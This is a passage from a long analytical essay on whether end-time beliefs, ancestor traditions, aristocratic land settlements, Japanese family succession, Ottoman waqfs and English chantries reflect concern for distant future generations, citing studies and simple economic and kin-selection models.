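where v is the cutoff, δ is the weight a person gives to money four weeks away, and p is the chance, in that person's opinion, that the world will still be going on as usual. They took δ from the median Adventist, which makes it 5/7, or about 0.71. With v at $500, p is then only 1.4%, so the typical Family Radio member was at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture. Most members had also said in the questionnaire that they were certain.

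People who profess such beliefs don't always act on them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide said the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them. By contrast, several of Camping's followers told the researchers that they were making material decisions with the date in mind, such as running down their savings.

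The sample was small, and about half of those who read the consent form declined to continue. Some thought the exercise was too much like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath. Those who objected were probably the stricter believers, though, so their absence should have made the group look less convinced. Augenblick and colleagues also varied the cost of believing, by giving some volunteers a 50% chance that their choice would count and others a 6% chance. The researchers suspected that people partly choose such beliefs, because they think faith itself earns salvation, and that some would give them up if believing cost more. The two groups made similar choices, but the sample was too small to reveal anything except a large difference.

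### Did Camping's followers care less about the future?

This experiment is good evidence that belief can change how far ahead people act. Camping published his prediction for 2011 in a book in early 2005, so people can't have inherited it genetically, and nobody in the study who was old enough to have savings had grown up with it. Followers learned it mostly from a broadcaster, which is oblique transmission. The Adventists shared nearly all of the followers' theology except the date. Camping may have appealed more to people who already lived from week to week, but that might explain a gap of a few dollars, and hardly the gap between $7 and $500.

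This result is much weaker evidence about concern. Augenblick and colleagues assumed that the two groups were equally patient (had the same δ), and so attributed the whole difference to their beliefs about the world ending (p). That assumption is reasonable, but it means their calculation could not have detected a difference in patience. The equation also leaves out concern for other people. Suppose a mother and a man who cares only about himself are both certain that the world will end on Saturday. She stops paying into her daughter's college fund, and he stops paying into his pension. Both would take the $5, although she loves her daughter as much as she did last year. Most of Camping's followers had spent much time warning other people. They may have seen this as a duty to God, but it doesn't look like indifference.

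One way to find out would have been to offer the same people the same choice in June. If their expectations were all that had changed, their cutoffs should have returned to about $7 once they accepted that the world was continuing. The researchers had promised anonymity and could not contact them again, so they read 1,538 posts from the followers' online forum instead. The posts show how members defended the prophecy, but not when they began to save again. Two hours after the predicted time, the moderator suggested that Camping might have got the time wrong and that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed too, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new times, usually within a day, until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

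The Adventists' answers suggest that a belief without a date works differently. On average they thought there was about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetimes, but they waited four weeks for two extra dollars. This is consistent, because if the 40% is spread evenly over forty years, the risk in any four weeks is about 0.1%, which should raise a $7 cutoff by less than a cent. But if the risk continues at the same rate for 300 years, the chance that the ordinary world lasts that long is only about 2%. An Adventist who reasoned this way could save sensibly for retirement and still see little point in endowing a school forever. Experiments that run for a few weeks would not detect this effect on long-term plans.

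### End-time belief and long-run risks

Political scientists have looked for such an effect in attitudes to climate change, where much of the benefit of acting today goes to later generations. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, argue that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices now for later benefits. In the 2007 survey they used, 56% of Americans said they believed in the Second Coming (HuffPost, *Climate Change Study*). Belief in it lowered by more than 12% the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act on global warming.

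Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* disputes this interpretation, based on 14 months of interviews and focus groups with conservative Christians. The survey question combined several claims, including that warming is a problem, that government should deal with it, and that catastrophe will follow otherwise. Many in the focus groups distrusted government. Every group also thought scientists were predicting the end of the world, and rejected the idea because they believed only the Bible could do that. Most participants said they had bank accounts, sent their children to college and otherwise planned ahead.

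The exceptions were people who felt sure that they were living in the last days. At a small-town Pentecostal church, a woman called Julie said of the polar bears, "of course I don't want them to die", but she thought that their fate was part of the world ending as it was supposed to, and that money spent on research would not help. Julie seems to have cared about the bears, but she did not believe she could do anything for them. A survey that recorded only her opposition to climate spending would not have distinguished this from indifference.

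Matthew Billet, Cindel White and colleagues (2026) measured several of these beliefs separately in *End of world beliefs are common*. Their main survey covered 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. About a third expected the world to end within their lifetimes. Participants said how near they thought the end was, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one type of global risk, such as pandemics or nuclear war, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, gives martial law and spending a massive share of the national budget as examples of such action.

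People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action, while people who expected a divine power to cause the end were less willing. Petrova reports that these patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. The associations were fairly large for a survey of this kind. According to Catholic Online's *Are We Living in the End Times?*, beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were.

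This suggests another explanation for what Barker and Bearce found. Believers in the Second Coming expect God to end the world, so Barker and Bearce's respondents may have opposed climate policy because they thought it could not change the outcome, regardless of how they felt about the people affected. Believers' views of the physical facts probably matter too. *Divine Attribution* argues that religion affects support for climate action only among Americans who deny that humans are responsible for climate change.

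In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet says that people who expect an early end "care deeply" about the future, contrary to earlier research that attributed short time horizons to them. The survey does show that they are not passive. But nearly all the risks it described could affect the respondents themselves, and someone who expects a catastrophe in their own lifetime has a selfish reason to want it stopped. Approving of martial law in a questionnaire also requires no sacrifice, whereas Camping's followers were giving up money. Respondents who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action, which is puzzling. Billet told DW that people who see a role for themselves in the apocalypse, and a utopia after it, can put up with threats that distress others. That would explain why they tolerated more risk, but not why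 they gave more support to extreme action.

### Are religious people more patient?

Most believers have no date in mind, so other researchers have looked for an effect of religion on ordinary patience. In *Religious People Discount the Future Less* (2012), Carter and colleagues found that people with stronger religious commitment were more willing to wait for larger rewards. The association was small but remained after they adjusted for sex and personality. Part of it seemed to arise because religious people felt that the future was close and approaching quickly.

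Other studies suggest the opposite. In *Relationship between intertemporal choice and following the path of least resistance*, people who discounted money more steeply believed more strongly in God and the afterlife, perhaps because they relied more on intuition in both cases. In Brown University's announcement (2017), one of the researchers stressed that the contribution was small and had many exceptions. Among 301 university students in another study, regular churchgoers also discounted money more steeply than the rest, but discounted medical treatment and education laws at about the same rate. So the direction of the association seems to depend on the sample and on what people are waiting for.

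Even a consistent correlation would not show that religion makes people patient. Patient people may be more likely to attend church, and parents who take their children to church may also make them save their pocket money. Experimenters have tried to avoid this problem with priming, in which they briefly bring religion to mind and see whether people choose differently. In *Religious Identity and Economic Behavior* (2016), Benjamin, Choi and Fisher had students unscramble sentences, some with religious content, before making economic decisions. They found no effect on discount rates. The primes did affect other choices, since Protestants who had seen them gave more to a common fund and Catholics gave less.

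Here too the results conflict. Rounding and colleagues (2012) offered participants $5 if they came back the next day or $6 if they came back in a week, and those primed with religion were more likely to wait the week. A later experiment found that participants discounted future rewards more steeply after moral and religious primes. *Impacts of religious semantic priming on an intertemporal discounting task* (2016) reports that religious priming influenced discounting, and connects the effect with brain systems used to value rewards and imagine the future.

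The failure to find an effect of religion on general patience is less damaging to a cultural account than it may seem. A prime reminds people of a religion they already have. If years of churchgoing have made someone patient, five more minutes of thinking about church may add nothing. Besides, most creeds have no bearing on whether to collect $5 tomorrow or $6 next week. Camping's did, and his followers' choices were extreme. The results of the two kinds of experiment are consistent if doctrine affects choices about the particular events it describes but has little effect on general patience.

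### Why doctrines about eternity spread

The most influential evolutionary account explains the spread of long-horizon doctrines by their effects on how people treat each other in the present. In *The Cultural Evolution of Prosocial Religions*, Norenzayan, Shariff and colleagues (2014) set out to explain why, over the last 12,000 years, large societies of cooperating strangers grew and religions with powerful gods who care about morality spread.

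Norenzayan and colleagues begin with innate tendencies. People easily attribute thoughts and wishes to others, so they can easily imagine a mind without a body. They also tend to see purposes in nature and to think of the mind as separate from the body. These tendencies evolved for other reasons, and Norenzayan and colleagues regard belief in spirits and gods as a by-product of them. That explains why every known society has supernatural beliefs, but not why only some gods attract worshippers. Zeus is as easy to imagine now as he was in ancient Athens, yet few people worship him now. To explain this difference, Norenzayan and colleagues turn to cultural learning, and especially to the fasts and other sacrifices by which believers show that they are sincere.

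People follow rules more carefully when they think someone is watching, so a trader who believes in an all-seeing god may deal honestly with a stranger he will never meet again. McNamara (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Religion, Spirituality and Ritual*, adds that being watched does not seem to be enough unless people also expect punishment. Groups with such beliefs would have cooperated better and had more children. They could then have grown at the expense of other groups by conquering them, attracting migrants or being copied by their neighbours. Norenzayan and colleagues call this cultural group selection. In their view, it gradually linked the supernatural with morality, although the earliest spirits had taken little interest in how people behaved.

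In this account, religion arises from innate tendencies that culture shapes. But the account explains cooperation, and Norenzayan and colleagues don't claim that prosocial religions lead people to plan further ahead. Nor do they claim that large-scale cooperation requires religion, since inherited leadership, property rights and markets can also support it. They do include belief in an afterlife that depends on good conduct among the beliefs that spread because they helped groups to compete. On this view, a trader who believes this may be thinking about eternity, but the group benefits from his honesty in everyday trade. Similarly, high fertility affects how many people will be alive in later centuries, but it doesn't require their ancestors to have cared how well they would live.

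A doctrine can also spread without helping the people who hold it. McNamara gives the example of a belief in a punishing, all-seeing God who wants believers to convert others. This belief may cause them considerable anxiety and still spread, because they pass it on. A long-horizon doctrine's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it is good for believers, let alone for people in 2400.

The theory does allow for religious duties to the unborn. The standards that gods enforce are often local, and a village could believe that God punishes anyone who cuts down a particular wood. Belief in divine punishment would then protect later villagers in the same way that it protects the trader's customers. The villagers would at first act out of fear, but they might come to value the wood for the sake of those who would inherit it. The test would be whether they still spared the trees after they stopped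 believing in the punishment.

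## How do ancestor traditions and family lines serve the unborn?

The spirits who enforce a village's rules are sometimes the villagers' own ancestors. *Kin selection favors religious traditions* (Stucky and Gardner, 2023) gives the example of the Bentian of southeast Borneo, who treat the "elders who came before" as the moral authority behind customary law. In *The interdependence of ancestors and their descendants*, Clark and Coe (2021) define ancestor worship as the shared acceptance of a claim that the dead influence their living descendants, or that the living influence the dead. The anthropologists Kathryn Coe, Craig Palmer and Lyle Steadman argue that ancestor worship, though it directs people's attention to the past, spread because it helped the ancestors to leave more descendants.

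### A founder's instructions

Coe, Palmer and Steadman call ancestor worship a "descendant-leaving strategy". Their argument in *Reconceptualizing the Human Social Niche* (Palmer, Coe and Steadman, 2016) starts from quarrels between siblings. A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is more closely related to itself than to any sibling. Natural selection should therefore favour mothers who get their children to share more than the children would choose to. The biologist Robert Trivers described this parent-offspring conflict in 1974.

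Palmer and colleagues extend the argument to later generations. Suppose a woman teaches her children to "treat each other as if you valued them as much as yourself", and to teach their own children the same. Her grandchildren will apply the rule to their siblings and first cousins, and her great-grandchildren will apply it to their second cousins too. She is equally related to all her descendants in a given generation, so she can expect to leave more descendants whenever one of them gives up something that is worth more to another. The rule can keep having this effect for centuries as long as each generation teaches it to the next, even if she only wanted her children to stop fighting over food.

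People can follow the rule only if they know who their distant cousins are. Coe and Palmer (2008), in *The Words of Our Ancestors*, argue that humans have no innate way of telling close kin from distant kin, and rely on inherited names and tribal dress. Names can link the members of a very large family. Among the Tiv of West Africa, some 800,000 people traced their descent from one founder. On the American Plains, kinship mattered so much that members of different tribes would not trade until a ceremony had made them father and son.

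Ethnographers often reported that people in tribal societies made sacrifices for very distant kin, although evolutionary theory predicts little help between people who share so few genes by descent. *Culture, Altruism, and Conflict Between Ancestors and Descendants* (Coe and colleagues, 2010) proposes that the founder's influence explains these sacrifices. This hypothesis holds that the tradition spreads because the founder's family grows, so unlike the theory of Norenzayan and colleagues, it does not require groups to compete with each other.

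### What does it cost to obey?

The founder gains from the rule, but a descendant who obeys it gives away more than is good for her. To find out why natural selection would not have made people immune to such teaching, Stucky and Gardner modeled a large population divided into groups of n couples each.

In each generation, a daughter leaves her group for good with probability d, and all sons leave. Mothers teach their daughters which other women descend from the same founder, and to value these "co-descendants" by an amount R. If R is 1, a woman is taught to value a co-descendant as much as herself, and if R is one half, as much as a sister.

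How much difference the rule makes depends on how often co-descendants meet. Two women in the same group are co-descendants if neither of them moved in from elsewhere, which has probability (1 − d)², and if they either have the same mother, which has probability 1/n, or have different mothers who were themselves co-descendants. Once the chance of being co-descendants, γ, is the same from one generation to the next, it equals

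γ = (1 − d)² / (n − (n − 1)(1 − d)²)

If a group has 20 couples and a fifth of daughters leave, γ is about 0.082, so a woman can expect one or two of the 19 other women in her group to be co-descendants.

Sisters are related by 1/2, first cousins by 1/8 and second cousins by 1/32. In this example, 39% of co-descendants are sisters and 24% are first cousins, and the rest are more distant. Their average relatedness is

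r = 2(n − (n − 1)(1 − d)²) / (4n − (n − 1)(1 − d)²)

which comes to about 0.23.

Stucky and Gardner assume that people help others in proportion to how much they value them. The average help that one woman in the group gives another is then γR if everyone obeys the rule, and γr if everyone acts on actual relatedness. If R is 1, average help is 0.082 under the rule and 0.019 under relatedness alone, less than a quarter as much. This gap measures the potential for what Coe and colleagues call ancestor-descendant conflict. Stucky and Gardner (2024) explain in *Ancestor-Descendant Conflict* that selection may favour ancestors who use tradition to make their descendants more altruistic towards each other than is best for the descendants' own inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness counts a person's effects on her own reproduction and on that of her relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness.

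In the model, a woman who gives an amount of help x to each of s women, related to her by r on average, changes her inclusive fitness by

s(rx − x²/2)

The benefit rises steadily with x, but the cost rises faster and faster, so the best amount of help is x = r. The table applies this to a woman in the example group. The units are arbitrary, so only the signs and relative sizes matter.

| What she does | Women she helps | Help to each | Change in inclusive fitness |
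|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing of the tradition and helps everyone a little | 19 | 0.019 | +0.003 |
| Learns who her co-descendants are, but helps them only as much as relatedness warrants | 1.6 | 0.23 | +0.041 |
| Accepts the rule in part | 1.6 | 0.40 | +0.019 |
| Obeys in full, with R = 1 | 1.6 | 1.00 | −0.417 |

A woman who obeys the rule in full does much worse than one who has never heard of the founder, because she values a second cousin as much as herself even though their relatedness is only 1/32. But a woman who accepts the rule in part does better than one who has never heard of the founder, because she also learns from the tradition who her relatives are. She stops spending effort on the seventeen or so women who are not related to her, and she gains more from this than she loses by being too generous to her relatives.

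Partial acceptance helps a woman only up to a point. With these numbers, she does only as well as a woman who has never heard of the founder when she values co-descendants at about 0.45, roughly twice their average relatedness (r). Stucky and Gardner's formulas imply that this break-even value is always less than twice r. It rises when more daughters leave, reaching about 0.81 if half do, because the few co-descendants who still live together are then mostly sisters. A founder can therefore make her descendants more generous, but if she asks for too much, they do worse than if they had never heard of her.

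The second row of the table shows a weakness in the hypothesis. A woman does best if she learns the family tree and ignores the duties. Stucky and Gardner accept that selection would not favour the tradition if people could easily separate the family tree from the duties. Teaching them together would make this harder, and some families in China do so by keeping genealogies that show members both their position in the family and their responsibilities.

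The model also makes three simplifying assumptions: a mother passes the tradition only to her daughters, people help each other in strict proportion to how much they value each other, and relatives who stay together do not compete for land or food. Stucky and Gardner did not fit the model to data from any real society, so it shows that a tradition like this could survive, but not that any real one survived for this reason.

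### Help for the living

In this model, women help only other women who are alive at the same time. Even so, the founder may have many more descendants in the tenth generation because the previous nine looked after their cousins, and the tenth will grow up among relatives who are ready to help. The tradition would work equally well if no one who followed it ever thought about the unborn.

Mothers have to pass the rule on, and Palmer and colleagues stress that preserving a tradition takes hard work. But a mother can do this work out of respect for the dead, or to give her daughters allies, without thinking about distant descendants. The word "strategy" can mislead here because it suggests that someone planned the result.

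Some ancestor traditions include a duty that directly concerns the future. In much of China, descendants are responsible for continuing the male line. Stucky and Gardner cite a 2018 study by Hu and Tian, who found that people more involved in ancestor worship married younger, had more children and were more likely to have at least one son. These are correlations, and families who practise ancestor worship may marry young for other reasons. The duty is also quite limited, because a man fulfils it by having a son, whether or not he cares how that son's great-grandchildren will live.

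### Is ancestor worship part of human nature?

If people everywhere believed their ancestors were watching, this could be evidence of an innate sense of belonging to a family line that extends far into the past and future. Steadman and others have claimed that ancestor worship is universal. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* (Peoples, Duda and Marlowe, 2016) tested how old and common it is, using ethnographers' accounts of 33 hunter-gatherer societies around the world.

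All 33 societies had animism, the belief that natural things such as animals, plants and thunder have intentions or a vital force. Of these societies, 79% believed in an afterlife, but only 45% worshipped ancestors. Only eight societies (24%) believed that ancestral spirits were active in human affairs. Part of the disagreement with Steadman is about definitions. The !Kung of southern Africa fear the spirits of the dead, often those of relatives who died recently, but do not worship their ancestors. A broad definition of ancestor worship might include them, but Peoples and colleagues' definition does not.

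Peoples and colleagues also placed the societies on a family tree, using genetic and linguistic evidence, and estimated which beliefs their last common ancestors were likely to have held. Those ancestors almost certainly held animist beliefs. The probability of ancestor worship was 0.5. For the active form it was 0.43 or 0.11, depending on the dates used for the tree's branches, and the researchers concluded that this form was probably absent. However, ancestor worship fits the tree very badly. The reported fit implies that societies gained or lost it about ten times, and when a trait changes that often, its distribution today is weak evidence about people who lived more than 60,000 years ago.

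An innate belief should not be this unstable, and animism, which does look like a product of ordinary human psychology, was not. Active ancestor worship seems to depend on how people live. According to Peoples and colleagues, earlier researchers linked it to societies that trace descent through one parent and leave important decisions to the kin group, where it strengthens the family's control of power and property. Foragers who eat what they find within a day or so, and have little to inherit, seldom believe that dead ancestors interfere in their lives.

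This is evidence about a belief and only indirectly about concern, since foragers who expect nothing from the dead may still worry about their grandchildren. The data are consistent with an innate attachment to close kin, but they count against the idea that people come to feel part of a long family line without being taught to.

### Land for a son not yet born

In Stucky and Gardner's model, daughters inherit only instructions, but a family with land can also control what its heirs are able to do. Primogeniture gives the estate to the eldest son, and an entail prevents him from selling it. English aristocrats combined the two in a contract called a settlement, which a father and his heir usually signed on the heir's wedding day. The heir gave up the right to sell the estate and became its tenant for life. After his death, it would go to the first son of the marriage, who had not yet been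 born when the contract was signed. By the mid-eighteenth century, about half the land in England was under such settlements.

Settlements came to protect unborn heirs for a more selfish reason than concern for later generations, according to *Childless Aristocrats* (Gobbi and Goñi, 2019). Before 1650, landowners could easily break a settlement because nobody defended the rights of an unborn son. During the upheaval after the English Civil War, landowners on both sides feared that the other side would confiscate their estates. An unborn child had not fought for the king or for Parliament, so an estate that legally belonged to him was harder to seize. Landowners began to appoint trustees to defend the child's interest, and the practice continued after the danger had passed.

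A settlement lasted only one generation, so the family had to persuade each new heir to sign. Custom put him under pressure, and fathers usually offered an income until he inherited. If the father died before his heir married, there was generally no settlement. The sixth Lord Craven, for example, died when his heir was barely eighteen. The heir was free to sell much of the land, and he did not marry until he was 37.

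Gobbi and Goñi used the deaths of fathers before their heirs' weddings to measure what settlements did. A father whose heir was born after several daughters was older, and so less likely to live until the wedding. In records of about 1,500 heirs of peers who married between 1650 and 1882, 17% of marriages were childless. They estimated that a settlement raised the chance of having children by about 15 percentage points, which would leave few couples childless except those who could not conceive. They found no effect on the number of children among couples who had any. Gobbi and Goñi (2021), the published version, reached the same conclusion by comparing heirs who were born after a girl with those who were not.

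Heirs with and without settlements grew up in the same class and presumably heard the same talk about the family name. If that talk had been enough to make them continue the line, the contract should have made little difference. Heirs who lost their fathers early may have heard less of it, but evidence from Scotland suggests that the contract itself mattered. Scottish entails were perpetual, so families did not need to renew them at each wedding, and Gobbi and Goñi found almost no effect of the heir's birth order there. An heir who could not sell the estate could benefit from its future value only by having a son to leave it to.

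### Why bind an heir?

Gobbi and Goñi also ask why a father would want to control what his son did with the land. The usual economic model of inheritance makes this hard to explain. If a father gives his son's welfare half the weight of his own, and his grandson's a quarter, he values his grandson half as much as his son. The son, with the same kind of preferences, values his own child half as much as himself. Father and son therefore agree on how much the son should keep and pass on, so a contract would change nothing.

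Now suppose the father weights his son at 0.5 and his grandson at 0.45, so he would like the two to share the estate almost equally. The son again gives his own child only half the weight he gives himself, so he will sell more of the land than his father would wish. Gobbi and Goñi use the term "dynastic preference" for valuing more distant generations nearly as much as the next one, as the father does. His conflict with his son is much like the one between Stucky and Gardner's founder and her descendants, in which the founder also sees later generations as near equals while each of them puts itself first.

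In Gobbi and Goñi's model, the heir also gains by signing a settlement. By signing, he can convince his father that he will have children, and he gets a larger share of the family's wealth in return. So settlements could arise without anyone being forced into them.

If aristocrats really had such preferences, they would be better candidates for far-future concern than anyone in Stucky and Gardner's model. But Gobbi and Goñi inferred the preferences from the contracts, and a father might have signed for other reasons, such as wanting his name to stay attached to his house. Primogeniture makes that motive more plausible. Adam Smith complained that it made beggars of all the children except the eldest. A founder who cared about his descendants as people would have little reason to favour the eldest son's children so heavily, and the ancestral rule that Palmer and colleagues describe would forbid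 it, whereas wanting to preserve the house would give him every reason to keep the estate undivided. Concentrating wealth might still have helped a family to leave more descendants, if one very rich heir could support more of them than several poorer ones, but that would not show that the founder was trying to do so.

### Adopted sons in Japanese firms

Japanese business families offer a test of whether people want to continue the house or the bloodline. The traditional Japanese household, the *ie*, was meant to pass from one head to the next for ever. If the head had no son, or only an unsuitable one, he could adopt a grown man, who took the family's name and swore allegiance to its ancestors. *Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) reports that 98% of the adoptions registered in Japan in 2004 were of adults. Adoption could even change how a family remembered its past.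 One anthropologist observed that when a household head was asked about his lineage, he would point to the ancestral tablets on the family altar and conveniently forget which of the dead had been adopted.

Mehrotra and colleagues studied companies listed on Japanese stock exchanges between 1949 and 1970, and followed them until 2000. Of the 425 successions they could analyse, 242 passed control to a blood heir and 42 to an adopted son or a son-in-law. In 22 of those 42 cases, the family passed over a biological son. The mother of one such son "could barely stand the pain", but accepted that the position had to be filled by merit.

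Choosing a son-in-law or adopted son as heir seems to have helped family businesses. Return on assets improved by about 2.2 percentage points more after one of them took over than after a blood heir did. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that families could choose from a much wider pool of talent, and that the risk of being replaced made biological sons work harder.

All but two of the heirs these families adopted also married a daughter of the family. A daughter's children are as closely related to the old head as a son's children (one quarter in both cases), so he could pass over his son and still leave the firm to his own grandchildren. Although these successions seem to put the house ahead of descendants, most are therefore consistent with a wish to continue both.

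The role of adoption is also in doubt. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, checked the seven heirs whom Mehrotra and colleagues name. Four had married into the family but had never been adopted, including Hirotaka Ono, whom the head of Suzuki Motor chose over his own son. They also argue that many post-war families adopted adults to reduce inheritance tax, since Japan taxes each heir's share separately. They suggest that high profits may be a cause of talented sons-in-law joining a firm rather than a result, because a successful firm can attract them more easily. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to rule out reverse causation statistically, and they had counted unadopted sons-in-law as "non-blood heirs" from the start. Still, the evidence is better for arranged marriage than for adoption. Choosing a capable manager also benefits parents who still own the shares.

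Japan does show that custom helps decide who can continue a family. Elsewhere in East Asia, families were expected to adopt blood relatives, and Japanese Confucians complained that their own country's practice was barbarous. This fits the mixed account, in which people start with a similar attachment to family and learn from their society what counts as continuing it. The two adopted heirs who did not marry a daughter would be the strongest evidence that a family could value the house above its bloodline. But two cases are too few to settle the matter, and Blind and Lottanti von Mandach wonder whether the family heads who adopted them had any children at all.

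## Do perpetual endowments show that their founders cared about the far future?

Unlike a family line, an endowment can continue without heirs. It needs only property, rules for using the income, and someone to follow the rules, so even a founder with no children can plan for the year 2400. In Ottoman Istanbul and medieval England, thousands of people set up endowments that were meant to last until the end of the world. Records from both places suggest that the welfare of later generations was seldom one of the founders' main aims.

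### An Islamic trust

A waqf is a trust under Islamic law in which an owner permanently gives up a building or piece of land and states in a deed what its income is for. A judge records the deed, and successive caretakers carry it out. No one may sell or inherit the property, or change the founder's instructions. From about the fifteenth century, some Ottoman judges also allowed "cash waqfs", which lent out money and spent the interest. Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, dates the legal form to the decades after 755. By about 1800, waqfs owned between a quarter and a third of all real estate in many parts of the Middle East.

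Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024), in *Keeping while Giving*, studied 2,394 waqf deeds from Istanbul, dating from the Ottoman conquest in 1453 to 1923. About half came from a census of waqfs in 1600, and nearly all the others from a random selection of later court registers. The sample covers ordinary waqfs, which made up more than 97% of the total. The rest were "state waqfs", which sultans, their relatives and top officials founded through a separate procedure.

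In one of the deeds, from 1672, a woman of some standing called Dilgüşâ Hatun endowed 400 kuruş (silver coins) to be lent at interest. She kept the income for life. After her death it would pay for prayers for her soul and those of her relatives, and would go to poor Muslims only if her instructions became impossible to follow. A century earlier, a commoner called İskender had endowed a house in an orchard. He would live there, followed by his wife, his children and their descendants. If the line died out, the benefit would pass to the imam of the local mosque, who in return had to recite a section of the Quran to the neighbours every day.

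| Primary purpose | Share of deeds |
|---|---|
| Support for the founder, the founder's relatives or both | about two-thirds |
| Prayers, mostly for the souls of founders and their families | 28% |
| Mosques and other religious services for the living | 28% |
| Water supply and other non-religious services | 11% |
| Education | 8% |
| Help for the poor | 6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a deed could have several purposes. For cash waqfs, Adıgüzel and Kuran could also work out how founders divided the money. Almost three-quarters went to prayers, about a sixth to founders and their families, and less than 2% to the poor. Of the 1,102 deeds that paid for prayers at some stage, 580 named the founder as a beneficiary and three named the poor. Another 201 paid for prayers for prophets. Prophets are certain of paradise, but Muslims believed that on Judgment Day a prophet would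 speak up for those who had prayed for him.

Adıgüzel and Kuran were studying inequality, so they treat a gift to one's descendants as a way of keeping wealth. İskender's deed deserves more credit as evidence of concern for the far future, because it provided for people who might be born in 1750. But he could have written it without caring about those people, because a waqf had to be perpetual. Even a man who only wanted the law's protection for his house had to say who would have it after he died, and who would have it after those heirs died.

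### Protection from the sultan

Living owners had good reasons to want that protection. Kuran points out that Middle Eastern rulers often confiscated property when they were short of money, and that nobody could believe a ruler who promised not to. Endowed property was sacred, so a ruler who seized it risked looking impious. In return, founders paid for fountains, schools and other services that made the ruler more popular. Kuran therefore calls the waqf a "credible commitment device". On this account, perpetuity benefited the founder in his own lifetime, because the rule that permanently protected the property from everyone also protected it from the current sultan.

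Waqfs had some protection from rulers. In the 250 years before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and mostly failed because judges resisted. In the 1470s Sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs to pay for his army and public works, but his son gave them back.

If Kuran is right, founders at the greatest risk of losing their property should have been the most likely to reserve the income for themselves. About half of the male commoners in the Istanbul sample did so. Converts to Islam, whom many suspected of opportunism, were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to do so than other founders of similar rank, and women of the lower elite were 10 to 15 points more likely than male commoners. War should have had the same effect, because it made sultans more eager for money, but founders were no more likely to reserve income for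 themselves in war years. Adıgüzel and Kuran suggest that war also made people poorer, and that the two effects cancelled out.

Other scholars regard the waqf as mainly charitable. Yaqeen Institute's *Financing Kindness as a Society*, by Khalil Abdur-Rashid, begins with the Prophet Muhammad's saying that a person's works end at death except for three things, including "ongoing charity". Muslim scholars took this to mean waqfs. Abdur-Rashid describes waqfs that ran hospitals, soup kitchens and libraries, as well as lodges in Mamluk Egypt for widows and divorced women. The model for these waqfs was an estate that the Prophet's companion Umar endowed for the poor, travellers, relatives and the freeing of slaves.

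This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "charity", which in Islamic law includes support for relatives, and partly about which waqfs people have in mind. Sultans and their circle founded all of Istanbul's great mosques and charitable complexes, but only three of the 2,394 ordinary deeds provided for a public kitchen as a primary purpose.

Still, the saying about ongoing charity suggests a motive that a count of beneficiaries would miss. If a founder's reward continues only while his gift does some good, even a selfish founder should care whether people will still be using it in three hundred years. His motive is still a near one, but his belief makes the reward depend on what later people need. About three-quarters of the non-religious services in the Istanbul deeds were for water supply, which people can be relied on to need. However, founders often benefited from the water themselves,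 since they put the fountain near their own house and ran a pipe indoors.

Founders who paid for non-religious services also tended to choose the less durable kind of waqf. Such services appeared in 31% of cash waqfs but only 8.5% of real estate waqfs. Money is easier to embezzle than land, and most cash waqfs disappeared within a century. Adıgüzel and Kuran suggest that these founders may not have minded much whether their waqfs lasted. But prayers were also about twice as common in cash waqfs, and founders would have wanted those to continue until Judgment Day. Founders may have chosen cash because it was easier to give or because interest rates were high, so their choice is weak evidence that they were indifferent to the future.

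### The price of a Mass for ever

The founders of English chantries wanted much the same thing as those who endowed prayers in Istanbul. The Catholic Church officially defined purgatory in 1274, at the Second Council of Lyons. Church rules prescribed seven years' penance for each mortal sin, and although confessors were often more lenient, almost everyone could expect to die with penance left to do. Leeson retells a story, popular with preachers, in which a monk's ghost complains to a friend that he has spent twenty years in purgatory, and the friend replies that the monk has only just died.

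A priest could normally say only one Mass a day, so anyone who wanted a daily Mass had to employ a priest full time. In the mid-fifteenth century that cost a little over £6 a year, plus vestments, books and a chalice. Over ten years, the priest would say 3,650 Masses.

Masses for ever cost surprisingly little more than Masses for a century. If an endowment earns a return r each year, the capital needed to pay out Y a year for T years is

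C = (Y / r) × (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

English land in this period commonly sold for about twenty times its annual rent, a return of 5%. At that rate, an income of £6 a year costs £75 for twenty years, £119 for a hundred years and £120 for ever. A founder who had already paid for a century could therefore make the income perpetual for about £1 more. In Istanbul, where the real interest rate averaged about 19% in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, payments after the first twenty years accounted for only 3% of the price of a perpetual income.

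At these prices, "for ever" is a sensible choice for anyone who cares even slightly about what happens after the first century, or who just likes how the phrase sounds. An endowment's length is therefore very weak evidence of how much its founder cared about the distant future, and what the founder wanted the money to do is better evidence.

### Paying the living to keep watch

Once a founder was dead, a monastery that had accepted his land could stop paying the priest and keep the rent. A statute of 1285 allowed a founder's heirs to recover the land if the services lapsed for two years. But since 1280 anyone giving land to the Church had needed a royal licence, and many founders had illegally gone without one to avoid the fee, so going to court on their behalf was risky.

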